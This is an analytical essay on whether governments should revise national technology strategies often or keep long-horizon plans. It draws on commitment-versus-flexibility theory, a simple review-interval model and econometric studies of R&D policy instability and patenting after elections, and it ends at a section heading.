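# Do frequently revised national technology strategies outperform stable long-horizon plans?

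## What counts as a national technology strategy, and as revising one

A national technology strategy is a published document in which a government sets goals and priorities for a technology, science or industry over several years. Such documents have become more common since the mid-2000s. China issued a science and technology plan for 2006 to 2020, Germany published a High-Tech Strategy in 2006, and the United States published an innovation strategy in 2009. In 2017 Canada published what most observers regard as the first national strategy for artificial intelligence. Some governments keep one plan for a decade or more, while others write a new one after every election. It is hard to tell which approach gives better results, partly because people use "strategy" and "revision" to mean quite different things.

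### The document and what lies beneath it

In *National strategies, agendas and plans*, the OECD defines strategies as expressing a government's vision of what science, technology and innovation should contribute to the country, setting priorities for public investment and identifying the focus of reforms. Meissner, in *Approaches for Developing National STI Strategies*, found no reasonable definitions in the literature and wrote new ones. Meissner's "technology strategy" covers all the measures by which public bodies try to influence the creation, use and spread of technological knowledge. Under this broad definition, a government could change its strategy without publishing anything. A comparison of how often governments revise their strategies therefore needs a narrower definition, in which the strategy is the document itself.

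The strategies examined in Hufnagl's *Unboxing innovation policy strategies* (2025) all set goals that reach past the next election, involve several ministries, and result from long negotiations between departments over the text. The study draws on 53 interviews with policymakers in Germany, Sweden and Britain and on the strategies of several other countries. The documents also combine existing measures with some new ones, which makes it difficult to say later what the strategy itself caused. Their purposes vary. *Towards a new vision of innovation through COVID-19?*, an OECD paper on 171 strategy documents from 11 countries, lists building consensus, managing the organisations involved, signalling a direction and serving the internal motives of the body that writes the document. A ministry may therefore rewrite its strategy for reasons that have little to do with technology.

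The number of revisions counted depends on how a strategy is defined. Hufnagl looked for innovation strategies and found that British governments had published a new one every ten years. The Institute for Government looked at industrial strategies and counted three in a decade in *All Change* (2017). For AI, Faveri and Bhasin (*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, 2026) searched 205 states for documents that were strictly about AI and covered the whole country. They included "action plans" and "policy frameworks" that met both conditions, excluded digital strategies with a section on AI, and counted every update as an additional strategy. A government that revises its AI policy inside a digital strategy would not appear in their data as having revised it.

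A strategy has three more layers beneath the document, which are its instruments, budget and institutions, and a government can change each of them separately. Instruments carry out the strategy and include grant schemes, tax credits, regulations and public laboratories. The budget funds them, and the institutions in charge are ministries, agencies and advisory councils. Instruments far outnumber documents. Faveri and Bhasin found 95 countries with an AI strategy by the end of 2025, and they cite an OECD catalogue of more than 1,000 AI policy initiatives. STIP Lab's *Overarching analysis of the 2025 EC-OECD STIP Survey data* uses "initiative" broadly, for public actions of any kind that pursue a goal of science, technology and innovation policy.

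The idea that parts of a policy change at different speeds comes from political science. In *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, Hall (1993) separated a policy's goals, the instruments used to reach them and the settings of those instruments. If the goal is to relieve the financial problems of old people, the instrument might be a pension and the setting would be the level of benefit. Hall sorted changes in British economic policy between 1970 and 1989 into three orders. First-order changes altered only the settings, such as the minimum lending rate. They were frequent and included most adjustments in the annual budget. Second-order changes, which happened several times, altered the instruments but kept the goals, as when the government introduced cash limits on public spending in 1976. The only third-order change, the move from Keynesian to monetarist economics, altered goals,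 instruments and settings together. In *Re-Visiting the New Orthodoxy of Policy Dynamics*, Howlett and Cashore (2007) divided policy into six elements, with ends and means each split into three levels from general ideas to specific rules. They warned that lumping these elements together can give researchers a misleading picture of how much has changed.

In Britain in late 2026, some layers of the strategy had changed while others had not. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. *Thousands of new jobs for young people as reindustrialisation to drive opportunity* (2026), from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, shows that in December the government was still using the Industrial Strategy and its Advisory Council. By then there were new "jobs plans" for manufacturing and the creative industries, and the business ministry had a new name, but the strategy document had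 not been revised.

### Horizon and cadence

A strategy's horizon is how far ahead it sets goals, and its cadence is how often the government revises it. A plan can look fifteen years ahead and still be revised every two years, though people often assume that "long-term" plans are also stable. The dates below for China, Germany and the United States come from Hufnagl. Those for Japan come from *第7期科学技術・イノベーション基本計画について* (2026), slides by the Japanese education ministry (MEXT), and from Jiji Press' *Japan to Promote R&D for Dual-Use Goods Technology* (2026).

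| Strategy | Horizon | Cadence |
|---|---|---|
| China, Medium- and Long-term Science and Technology Development Plan | 15 years (2006 to 2020) | One plan for the whole period |
| Japan, science and technology basic plans | 5 years | Every 5 years since 1996 |
| Germany, High-Tech Strategy | Beyond the next election; one version looked to 2025 | New versions in 2006, 2010, 2014 and 2019 |
| United States, Strategy for American Innovation | Open-ended "grand challenges" of the century | Published 2009, updated 2011 |

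The American strategy most clearly combined long-term goals with early revision. Its challenges included solar cells as cheap as paint and a device the size of a sugar cube that could hold the contents of the Library of Congress. The Obama administration updated the strategy after two years.

A distant date in a title can also mislead. Hufnagl points out that it does not necessarily come with milestones, timelines or indicators. The date also doesn't show how long the document will last. Burnham promised a ten-year plan for Britain in his first speech as prime minister, and in November Gopal (2026), in *Andy Burnham's 10-year plan*, was still asking when it would appear. How long the plan lasts will depend on later governments.

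### Refresh, replacement, churn and responsiveness

A refresh is a new version of a strategy that keeps the earlier version's main goals and institutions. For example, the Government of Japan's *Science, Technology, and Innovation Basic Plan* (2021) kept the previous plan's goal of "Society 5.0", a society that closely joins digital and physical systems to serve both economic growth and social needs.

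A replacement drops the earlier strategy's goals, institutions or name. Sweden replaced its 2004 strategy, *Innovative Sweden*, with a new Swedish Innovation Strategy in 2012. The line between a replacement and a refresh is not always clear. Germany kept the High-Tech Strategy's name through four versions, then published a "Future Strategy" as its successor in 2023. The change of name makes that a replacement, however much the two texts overlap.

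Policy churn is the repeated replacement of strategies, instruments or bodies before anyone can know their results. The worst British case may be English further education, which offers vocational courses mainly to people who do not go to university. The Institute for Government counted 28 major pieces of legislation on it in 30 years, under 48 secretaries of state. Churn can happen even when the content of policy changes little. The institute's *Churn in ‘levelling up’ policies in the UK* calls Britain's switch from one industrial strategy to another in 2021 "a good example of policy churn" because the two documents had so much in common.

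Responsiveness is how quickly and how well a government adjusts a strategy when the facts behind it change. Japan's five-year planning cycle did not prevent it from changing policy instruments and institutions quickly during the pandemic. Covid-19 exposed how slowly Japanese offices, schools and government had gone digital. By July 2020 the government had a new policy on the use of IT, in October it reorganised the ministers' meeting on digital government, and in February 2021 the cabinet approved a set of digital reform bills. The new five-year plan followed in March.

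Howlett and Cashore offer a usable test for telling responsiveness from churn, which is whether successive changes keep moving in the same direction. Changes that do so accumulate, as in a study of farm policy they cite, where small adjustments to subsidies gradually amounted to a transformation. Changes that go back and forth leave policy roughly where it was. Local industrial strategies in England look more like this second pattern, since Burnham has told the House of Commons that the government will revive them, according to Business Quarter's *Government shifts industrial policy towards regions* (2026). The test is only a guide, because it needs some years of history and a reversal can be the right response to new facts.

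Howlett and Cashore also describe a case in which a stable objective forced a change in policy, a mechanism they compare to a thermostat. In the forests of the American Pacific Northwest, the durable objective of protecting endangered species led to a drastic change in logging rules, although the institutions stayed the same. A long-term plan with firm objectives can work this way if someone monitors whether those objectives are being met.

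### What "outperform" could mean

If one country revises its strategy every two years and another keeps its plan for ten, researchers could use at least five measures to judge which did better.

The simplest measure of a strategy's performance is whether the government spent what it promised. MEXT's slides compare the spending target of each past Japanese plan with the sum spent. A second measure is private investment, which many strategies are meant to attract. Japan's target for fiscal 2026 to 2030 is 180 trillion yen from government and business together. The government's share is 60 trillion, so most of the target depends on firms' decisions. A third measure is scientific output. In its summary of the new plan, *第７期「科学技術・イノベーション基本計画」のポイント*, Japan's Cabinet Office uses the country's world rank by number of top-level papers, and aims for third place.

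The fourth measure, whether the country met its targets, is less neutral than it sounds, because it depends on who wrote the targets and whether they last until their due date. The British press release of December 2026 contains a commitment to 45,000 apprenticeships a year from 2030. If a later government drops the commitment in 2029, nobody will record it as met or missed. Replacing targets often can therefore make a country's record look better than it is.

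The fifth is fit with current technology. Meissner argues that a strategy is already partly out of date when the government publishes it, because the companies, laboratories and officials it describes have changed during the drafting. Meissner adds that such systems rarely change much over short periods without a major shock. How much fit matters therefore depends on the field, and it should matter more in AI than in most.

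These measures can give different results. A government can spend all the money it promised while its scientists fall in the rankings, or publish an up-to-date strategy every year and fund none of it. The choice of measure can also bias the comparison. Spending as promised and meeting targets favour stable plans, since a government that has abandoned a plan can hardly keep to it. Fit with technology favours frequent revision almost by definition. Private investment and scientific output are fairer tests, but a strategy has the least influence over them because so much else affects them.

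### Why a fair test is hard

No set of countries differs only in how often they revise their strategies, so the ideal test isn't possible. Meissner notes that many countries, if not all, have a strategy for science, technology and innovation, so there is no group without one to serve as a baseline. AI strategies are less widespread. Faveri and Bhasin found them in 95 of the 205 states they searched, with another 30 states preparing one. But the first states to adopt them were a small group of technologically advanced ones, so comparing them with states that have none would mostly pick up differences in wealth and research capacity. Governments also study one another's documents, so a country can borrow what its neighbours learned by revising without revising as often itself. This shrinks the difference that a researcher hopes to measure.

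Reverse causation is a more serious problem. Hall's account of British economic policy largely describes governments that changed course because they were unhappy with the results, and Hall expected accumulated failures to play a key part in the largest shifts. If governments revise their strategies more often when results are poor, revision and poor results will be correlated even where revision helps.

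For example, suppose research output grows by 3 per cent a year in five countries, and their governments leave their strategies alone. In five others it grows by 1 per cent, and the governments rewrite their strategies, which raises growth to 1.5 per cent. A researcher who then compared the two groups would find the rewriters 1.5 points behind and might conclude that rewriting does harm, when it raised their growth by half a point. The bias can also run the other way. If the slow growth was a spell of bad luck that would have passed anyway, the new strategy will get credit for the recovery.

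A partial remedy is to look at revisions prompted by something other than bad results. Japan revises its strategy on a fixed timetable. Hufnagl found that German governments brought out a new strategy after each election, although governments in trouble also lose elections more often. The Institute for Government mentions ministers who want to make their mark and undo a predecessor's priorities. Their revisions have less to do with results, but the same ministers may cut budgets and reorganise departments at the same time, which makes it difficult to tell which change had which effect.

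Finally, the evaluation lag is the time between the start of a policy and when its effect can be measured. The Institute for Government observes that improving skills or regional productivity takes longer than three or even five years, and that British governments scrap many schemes before they have had a chance to succeed. If a government revises its strategy before the lag has passed, the effects of the old strategy appear during the new one and are easily credited to it, so the countries that revise most also leave the least evidence about whether their strategies worked.

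### Three records

Japan has written a five-year science and technology plan on a fixed timetable since 1996, and the seventh runs from fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2030. The fixed timetable makes reverse causation much less of a concern, but because the interval hardly varies, Japan's record alone cannot show what more or less frequent revision would have done.

Britain has rewritten its industrial strategy repeatedly and at irregular intervals, often when ministers or governments changed. Its record is relevant to the drawbacks of replacing a strategy, but it is also the case where the effects of a new document are hardest to separate from those of the politics around it.

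The first national AI strategies date from 2017. Now 95 countries have one, and most major economies have updated theirs or are doing so. These strategies are the best cases for studying how well strategies fit a fast-moving technology, but few are old enough to have long-run results.

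## What theory predicts about how often to revise

Most of the relevant theory comes from economists and regulation scholars studying other subjects, such as inflation, retirement savings and air pollution, but their arguments apply fairly well to technology strategies. A government gains by keeping a strategy stable because firms and researchers plan around it, but it also gains by revising the strategy as the facts behind it change.

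### The case for commitment

The classic argument for keeping to a plan is time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave patents as an example. A government does well to promise inventors a monopoly because this encourages them to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it. A government that always did what looked best at the moment would therefore cancel the patent, and inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent.

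In their two-period model, firms choose what to do in year one partly by guessing the policy of year two. When year two arrives, a government that decides afresh each year treats those choices as fixed and picks the best policy from there. It therefore ignores how the expected year-two policy affected year-one choices, which a planner at the start would have taken into account. This happens even if the government is well informed and far-sighted.

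Kydland and Prescott also simulated something close to frequent revision. A government sets a tax credit for investment, economists estimate how firms respond, and the government picks the best credit given that estimate. Firms then adapt to the new policy, so the estimate goes out of date and the government revises again. In one run, performance improved in the first two rounds but deteriorated after the third. The process finally settled on a policy that was worse than never varying the credit, and the difference was equivalent to the main variables being about 10 per cent off target. In another run the process never settled, and each revision produced larger swings. Most runs did settle, and they said their models were far from a tested theory of the economy, so the simulation shows only that repeated, well-meant revision can do harm.

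They wanted simple rules that could be changed, but only slowly and with difficulty except in emergencies, for instance because a new rule takes effect only after two years. For a technology strategy, this is an argument for giving notice of changes, which a government could do even if it revised quite often. The argument applies more strongly to policy instruments such as tax credits, which have legal force, than to strategy documents, which bind nobody. Firms will value a strategy's stability only if they believe that the instruments follow it.

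Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, models how doubt about whether a policy will last affects investment. An investor who responds to a reform pays to move capital into the favoured activity and pays again to take it out if the reform is reversed. Doubt therefore acts like a yearly tax on the investment, equal to the yearly probability of reversal times the sum of those two costs. If the costs total three-quarters of the price of the capital, a 10 per cent chance of reversal lowers the return by 7.5 percentage points, and the government would need a subsidy of that size to offset it. The model assumes that investors care only about the average return, and more cautious investors would need a larger subsidy.

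A good reform can do harm if investors doubt it will last. Suppose a reform raises the return on capital by 10 points, which is a large gain. Investors will still have less reason to invest than before if they put the yearly chance of its collapse above 13.3 per cent. A government that replaces a mediocre but settled strategy with a better one runs this risk. Rodrik noted that a reform can instead reduce doubt when the old policy is visibly breaking down. Even a short-lived reform may have a lasting effect, since capital that has already moved will stay where it is if the reversal is small.

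### A plant that waits for the next strategy

Doubt can also delay investment without preventing it. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) showed why, using the example of a factory whose product might rise or fall in price. He and Avinash Dixit later expanded this approach into a standard textbook. The example here keeps Pindyck's cost and interest rate but replaces the uncertain price with an uncertain subsidy.

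Suppose a firm can build a plant for $800 but cannot resell it. The plant earns $100 a year forever, starting immediately, and half of that is a subsidy. The interest rate is 10 per cent. Next year the government will publish a new strategy, which may permanently withdraw the subsidy.

| What the firm expects | Value of building now | Value of waiting a year and building only if the subsidy survives |
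|---|---|---|
| The subsidy will certainly stay | $300 | $273 |
| 12% chance of withdrawal | $240 | $240 |
| 50% chance of withdrawal | $50 | $136 |
| 50% chance of withdrawal, but existing plants keep the subsidy | $300 | $136 |

If the subsidy is certain, the plant's income is worth $1,100 today and the firm builds now for a gain of $300. With an even chance of withdrawal, later income averages $75 a year and the gain from building now falls to $50. If the firm waits a year, it can build only if the subsidy survives. That gives it an even chance of a $300 gain next year, which is worth $136 today. So it waits, although building now would still be profitable. To get the plant built this year, the government would have to add a one-off grant of about $86, more than a tenth of the plant's cost.

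The threshold is a 12 per cent chance of withdrawal, which isn't high for a country that rewrites its strategy after most elections. This is why Pindyck thought stability and credibility might matter more for investment than tax incentives. He also called the gap between theory and evidence "disturbing", because nobody knew how large such effects were in practice.

The firm in the example can wait only because the opportunity will still be there next year. If a rival might take the market first, waiting is worth less. Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, also assumed that opportunities last, and found that uncertainty about a coming tax change always leads a firm to hold back for a while. The pause is short if there is little uncertainty, and it begins later if the change is far off. Once the government decides, firms carry out the projects they postponed and investment booms. Much of the investment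 that a revision holds up is therefore only delayed. But a government that revises every year may keep its firms waiting much of the time.

The last row of the table gives the opposite result, because the firm hurries to build before the subsidy closes to newcomers. Boomsma and Linnerud (2015), in *Market and policy risk under different renewable electricity support schemes*, found both responses in a model of power projects. The prospect that support will end slows investment if the change also applies to existing plants, and speeds it up if it doesn't. Hassett and Metcalf (1994), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, found that uncertainty about taxes can also bring investment forward, because tax rates stay constant for years and then jump. In theory, then, the harm comes from revisions that break promises to people who have already invested, rather than from frequent revision itself,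 and a government can avoid most of it by honouring the terms under which they invested.

### The case for flexibility

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government can easily change its course but cannot foresee the harm it may do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct and continuing to look for errors. For strategies, this favours early and frequent revision, before many firms have invested around the first version.

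Pindyck's reasoning applies to governments as well as firms. A firm that builds a plant gives up the option of waiting for better information, and so does a government that commits for ten years to one reactor design or one kind of chip. Pindyck's own example was a wilderness that someone might pave over for a parking lot, where uncertainty about its future value is a reason to hold off. But firms would like the government to commit so that they can safely invest, which conflicts with the government's reason to wait.

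Flexibility is only useful if the government learns something between revisions. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) defines planned adaptation as a government committing in advance to re-evaluate a policy from scratch and making a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review. The researchers checked 32 American initiatives for reviewing existing rules. In six cases, agencies had promised reviews every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any had taken place. Some agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence, which the paper calls "changing without learning". Others learned from their reviews but did not change their rules. For example, the highway safety agency published many studies of its rules but, as far as its staff knew, never adjusted one as a result.

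Only five initiatives met both conditions: air quality standards, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. Agencies had reason to resist, since officials worried about enforcing a rule that might soon change, seeming to flip-flop, and the cost of reopening old decisions. McCray and colleagues suspected that regulated firms, too, would rather live with a poor rule than a changing one. In the main cases the push came from outside the agency, usually from Congress. The survey doesn't measure whether planned adaptation gave better results than ordinary regulation, but it does show that a promise to review does little without a budget for evidence and someone to enforce the promise. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation*, the report of a 2016 conference, addressed both how law can keep up with technology and how regulated parties can cope with changing rules.

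### How much leeway to give

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) combines the two cases in a model of a person who wants to save but will be tempted to spend, and who will later learn privately how much spending is needed. A strict savings plan protects against temptation but ignores the new information, while complete freedom lets the person use that information but offers no protection. Under fairly general conditions, the best arrangement is a minimum level of savings with free choice above it. The paper also applies this result to governments that value public spending more than citizens do, where the equivalent rule is a simple spending cap.

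How much leeway a government should have depends on how strong the temptation is compared with how much real needs vary. In the version of the model with two possible levels of need, the government should have leeway only if the weight it gives future benefits, as a share of the weight citizens give them, is above the ratio of the lower need to the higher. Take a government whose share is 70 per cent. If the need for spending is 0.9 in quiet years and 1.1 in busy ones, the ratio is 0.82 and the government should have no leeway. If the needs are 0.5 and 1.5, the ratio is 0.33 and it should have some. A strategy for a settled industry resembles the first case, and one for a fast-moving technology resembles the second.

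Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected part of this result. They showed that the best arrangement can include money burning, a deliberate waste that discourages claims of high need. Applied to strategies, this would mean letting a minister revise ahead of schedule but imposing a burden, such as a compulsory public assessment. This is a plausible extrapolation from a savings model.

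### A simple rule for the review interval

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the two cases fit together. Let K be the total loss from one revision, including the months of drafting and negotiation between ministries and the investment that firms postpone or abandon. Let v be the speed at which the strategy goes out of date, so that the yearly loss from misfit is zero just after a revision and grows by v each year.

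If the government revises every T years, the revisions cost K/T a year on average, and the misfit costs vT/2 a year, because it rises steadily from zero to vT. The average yearly cost is

K/T + vT/2

Longer intervals shrink the first part and enlarge the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the best interval

T* = √(2K/v)

Warehouse managers use the same algebra to decide how often to reorder stock. With a revision cost of K = 8 and a rate of technological change of v = 1, the best interval between revisions is 4 years. If the technology changes sixteen times as fast, so that v = 16, the best interval falls to 1 year and the yearly cost is 16. A government that kept its four-year interval would have a yearly cost of 34. But if yearly revision makes firms distrust the strategy, and that distrust raises K to 32, the best interval is 2 years.

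Because of the square root, a sixteenfold rise in the speed of change shortens the best interval only to a quarter of its length. Small errors in the interval also add little to the yearly cost. Where 4 years is best, an interval of 2 or 8 years raises the yearly cost only from 4 to 5, but an interval of 1 or 16 years more than doubles it. The choice between three and four years is therefore hardly worth debating, though the choice between one and ten is.

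The formula's implications for timing also match Collingridge's. When a technology is young, K is low because few firms have sunk money around the strategy, and v is high because the technology is changing quickly. Both favor short intervals between revisions, and the intervals should lengthen as the industry settles.

### A different interval for each layer

K and v differ between the layers of a strategy. Grant levels are easy to change, and the right level shifts with prices. Changing the national goal disrupts everyone who has planned around it, and goals rarely go out of date in a year. The figures below are again invented.

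| Layer | K | v | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 50 | 1 | 10 years |
| Institutions | 32 | 1 | 8 years |
| Instruments | 18 | 4 | 3 years |
| Settings, such as the level of a grant | 2 | 4 | 1 year |

A government that revises each layer at its own interval has a total cost of 34 a year. If it rewrites all the layers together, as it does when it replaces a strategy, its lowest possible cost is 45 a year, with a full rewrite about every four and a half years. Rewriting everything at once may save some work, but it becomes the better choice only if the saving cuts the cost of a full rewrite from 102 to below about 58. That seems unlikely when most of the cost is lost confidence. Hall's history of British economic policy shows much the same pattern.

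The question of whether frequent revision beats a stable plan may be badly posed, because a strategy with a ten-year goal and yearly adjustments to its policy settings is both stable and frequently revised. In practice, this would mean refreshing the strategy regularly and replacing it only when its goals no longer make sense.

### Calendar reviews and event triggers

The formula assumes that a strategy goes out of date steadily, which would make fixed review dates the natural choice, but sometimes the facts change suddenly. Suppose K is 8, the next scheduled revision is two years away, and a breakthrough adds 16 a year to the loss. Waiting would add 32 to the loss, which is more than the 8 needed to revise now. As a rough test, an early revision is worthwhile if the extra yearly loss multiplied by the years left exceeds K. With two years left, that means an extra loss of more than 4 a year.

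The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years. The agency has often missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits. Still, McCray and colleagues judged the programme the most fully developed case of planned adaptation, because Congress also funded research for the coming reviews. The standard for airborne particles first covered total dust, then particles under 10 micrometres, then those under 2.5, as studies showed that the small ones did most of the harm.

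In aviation, events trigger reviews. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident and also studies near misses. Congress separated it from the transport department in a 1975 law, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations. It has since issued well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities have carried out more than 80 per cent of them.

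Neither approach would have suited the other field. The evidence that fine particles are dangerous came from years of studies rather than a single event, so a system that waited for an accident could easily have missed the danger. Reviewing aircraft safety every five years might leave a faulty door in service for years. A fixed review date also gives researchers a reason to produce evidence by then, while they can't plan studies around an accident.

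A weakness of event triggers is that someone must decide whether the event has happened. If a minister can declare a "fundamental change in circumstances" at will, the minister in effect has full discretion, and Kydland and Prescott's objection applies again. Amador and colleagues pointed out that if outsiders can observe and verify the new facts, the rule can cover them in advance, and commitment no longer conflicts with flexibility. "A serious accident, as defined in the regulations" is far easier to verify than "significant technological progress".

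Stokey found that investment pauses before a scheduled policy change whose content is unknown, and that it also pauses when the date is random, provided the change is not too unlikely. A well-defined trigger that is rarely met may therefore cause little delay, and firms may mind it less than a fixed date. A sensible design is a scheduled review at a moderate interval, plus a short list of verifiable events that bring it forward.

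### What a quick revision cannot learn

Yearly revisions let a government respond to changed circumstances, but not to results that take five years to appear. Suppose a government starts a research grant scheme in 2027 whose effect on companies takes five years to measure. When officials revise the strategy from 2028 to 2031, they can take account of new technologies, prices and competitors, but they won't know whether the grants worked. If they also alter the scheme each year, evaluators in 2032 will have five slightly different schemes and no clear result for any of them.

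The evaluation lag therefore lengthens the best interval between revisions, because v should include only the misfit that officials can see and correct at the time. With K = 8 and v = 16, the formula gave an interval of 1 year. If officials can see only a quarter of that misfit, v is effectively 4 and the best interval becomes 2 years.

Governments can reduce the problem without slowing every revision by leaving an instrument unchanged until it has been evaluated and revising the other layers around it. They can also use earlier signs, such as how many firms apply for a grant, though these may be weak evidence of its final effect. The air quality reviews drew on a ten-year research programme that spanned more than one review cycle, so each review could use the evidence available by then. McCray and colleagues suggested that a review cycle longer than five years might be adequate, given the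 pace of the science.

### Where the model fails

Nobody has measured K or v for a real strategy, and they are hard to express in the same units. The formula also treats K as fixed, but Rodrik's argument implies that it rises with each recent reversal and is lower for governments with a record of keeping their promises. Countries that have revised too often may therefore need longer intervals than the formula suggests, at least until firms trust them again.

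The model also assumes that a revision removes all the misfit, but a new strategy may be worse than the old one. Meissner pointed out that even a good strategy starts out of date. If drafting takes a year, the strategy is a year behind on the day it appears, which adds v to the yearly cost however often it is revised. In the fast-moving case with v = 16, a year of drafting doubles the lowest possible cost from 16 to 32. Faster drafting would reduce this added cost.

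The most serious failure is that politics often determines when a strategy is revised. New governments and ministers gain from announcing their own strategy, while their successors bear most of the lost credibility. If each revision causes a loss of 32 for the country but only 2 for the minister, and v is 1, the best interval is 8 years for the country and 2 years for the minister. Revising every 2 years then causes the country a loss of 17 a year instead of 8. This is the temptation in Amador's model, and it is a reason to set review dates in law or have a body outside the ministry set them.

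Kydland and Prescott assumed that society has one agreed objective that does not change. In practice, people disagree about goals and their goals change, which is partly why elections exist. When voters choose a government with different goals, a new strategy has a value that the formula leaves out. A law that fixes the review date can restrain a minister who only wants to rebrand the existing strategy, but a parliament that disagrees with the old goals can repeal the law.

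## Statistical studies of unstable policy, research spending and patents

Economists who test these ideas with data rarely study national strategies, and instead use things that are easier to count, such as the generosity of tax breaks, election dates and the number of patents. Most of their studies examine how firms' research and development (R&D) responds when government policy keeps changing or when future policy is uncertain.

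### Support that varies and support that reverses

Guellec and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie (2003), in *The impact of public R&D expenditure on business R&D*, studied 17 OECD countries over about two decades. They found that public money adds to what firms spend on research rather than replacing it. A dollar of direct funding, through grants or procurement, led to about $1.70 of research. Tax breaks also raised business R&D, but only for a short time.

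They then tested whether stability mattered, using 199 observations from 1984 to 1996. For each type of support, they added a term to the regression that multiplies the support by a measure of how much it varied, based on its standard deviation. The term for direct funding was −18.412, which means that extra funding brought less business R&D where funding varied more. Its t-statistic was −4.65. (A t-statistic compares an estimate with its margin of error, and researchers usually treat a value beyond about 2 in either direction as unlikely to be chance.) The term for tax breaks was 3.400, with a t-statistic of 2.82. This positive term means that tax breaks also brought less business R&D where they varied more, because the tax variable is the B-index, the pre-tax return a firm needs to justify one dollar of R&D, which is lower when the tax system is more generous.

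The R&D a country lost depends on how much its policy varied as well as on these coefficients, so a coefficient as large as 18 need not mean a large loss. The evidence is also limited because stability is measured as a standard deviation over the whole period. This gives each country a single score, so despite the 199 observations, the analysis is largely a comparison of 17 countries. Countries with erratic funding may also have other problems that discourage research, such as volatile public finances.

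A standard deviation also doesn't show whether a policy changed once or went back and forth. Suppose that over six years one country offers a tax credit of 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 20 per cent, while another offers 10, 20, 10, 20, 10 and 20. Both credits have a standard deviation of 5 points, even though the first government changed its credit only once and the second reversed direction four times.

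Westmore (2013), in *Innovation and Growth*, therefore counted reversals, cases where a country made its R&D tax treatment more generous immediately after making it less generous, or vice versa. Across 19 OECD countries, this count had no statistical relation to the standard deviation, so the choice of measure matters.

Westmore's regressions for business R&D cover 1983 to 2008. On average, a 1 per cent fall in the cost of R&D to firms was associated with a long-run rise of about 1 per cent in the stock of private R&D. Moving from the American tax treatment of 2008 to the more generous Japanese one would eventually raise the stock by just under 6 per cent. In the countries that reversed policy most often, the effect of R&D costs was not statistically different from zero. The regression that tested this combined a basic effect of −0.80 with an extra term of 1.33 for these countries (t-statistic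 2.17).

The two countries are Australia and Belgium, and the result depends entirely on them. When Westmore widened the group to the top quarter or the top half of the ranking, the estimate kept its sign but was no longer statistically significant. Anything else unusual about the two countries could have produced the same result. If the result is real, it suggests that a government can reverse its policy occasionally without much harm, but its tax credit stops working once firms come to expect reversals.

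Varum and Viegas (2015), in *Impact and complementarity of public support to business funded R&D*, also examined instability in 16 OECD countries from 1981 to 2008. They used difference GMM, which looks at changes from year to year and uses earlier values of the variables to isolate changes that current R&D could not have caused. This helps because governments may adjust their funding in response to business R&D. However, the method is designed for samples with many units and few years, and this one has 16 countries and 27 years. All three studies also use much the same rich countries in overlapping decades, so they are not independent tests.

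Reverse causation is still a concern with this kind of data, because ministers may change their support most often when business research is disappointing. Researchers can use elections to get around this problem, since many countries fix election dates by law.

### Patents after national elections

Bhattacharya, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *What Affects Innovation More*, used data from 43 countries from 1976 to 2010 and treated national elections as times when firms don't know what policy will be. To compare countries on one scale, they counted patents filed at the US patent office and assigned each to the country where its inventor lived. They expected firms to adapt to existing policy but to hold back when they did not know which policy would come next. For example, an American energy company might wait to learn who had won an election before choosing between research on solar cells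 and research on fracking pumps.

Patents fell by 1.8 per cent in the year after an election. Citations, which show how much later inventors drew on a patent, and a measure of originality also fell. The largest of these declines was 3.5 per cent. Elections reduced the number of exploratory patents, which do not build on the owner's earlier ones, but had no effect on patents that do.

The party in power, by contrast, made no difference to the number of patents, though patents under right-wing governments received fewer citations and were less original. "Policy" in this study means only whether the government was left-wing, centrist or right-wing, so the result doesn't show that the content of innovation policy is unimportant. The studies of tax breaks suggest that it does matter.

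To guard against reverse causation, Bhattacharya and colleagues compared each industry in each country with itself over time, and controlled for economic growth, worldwide trends and the industry's patents in the previous year. They then looked only at close presidential elections. Constitutions usually fix the dates of presidential elections, whereas some governments can call a parliamentary election when it suits them. Firms also can't easily predict the winner of a close race. After these elections, patents fell by about 4.6 per cent and citations by about 15 per cent.

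They also grouped the countries by ethnic composition, arguing that elections are more disruptive in divided societies. Patents fell after elections in the most divided countries but not in the least divided ones. They then compared industries within the same country and year, which rules out anything that affected the whole country at once, and found a larger fall in the industries that innovate most.

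The close-election test relies on only 11 elections with a margin of 5 points or less. Three were American, and the others took place in Argentina, Colombia, the Philippines, Poland, Uruguay and Venezuela, countries whose inventors file far fewer patents in the United States. In an industry with only a few patents, one or two more or fewer can change the percentage a great deal. Close elections also aren't random. Jens (2017), in *Political uncertainty and investment*, found that close elections for US state governors are related to economic downturns. Correcting for this more than doubled the estimated fall in firms' investment, so the close-election test may understate the harm.

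It is also unclear how much of the fall in patents was permanent. In the model Bhattacharya and colleagues used, 67 to 85 per cent of a change in one year carries over to the next. At 75 per cent, an initial fall of 1.8 per cent would eventually add up to about 7 per cent of one year's patents. But the model assumes that the effect fades gradually. If firms instead catch up after the election, as in Stokey's theory of postponed investment, the total loss would be much smaller.

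### R&D spending before governors' elections

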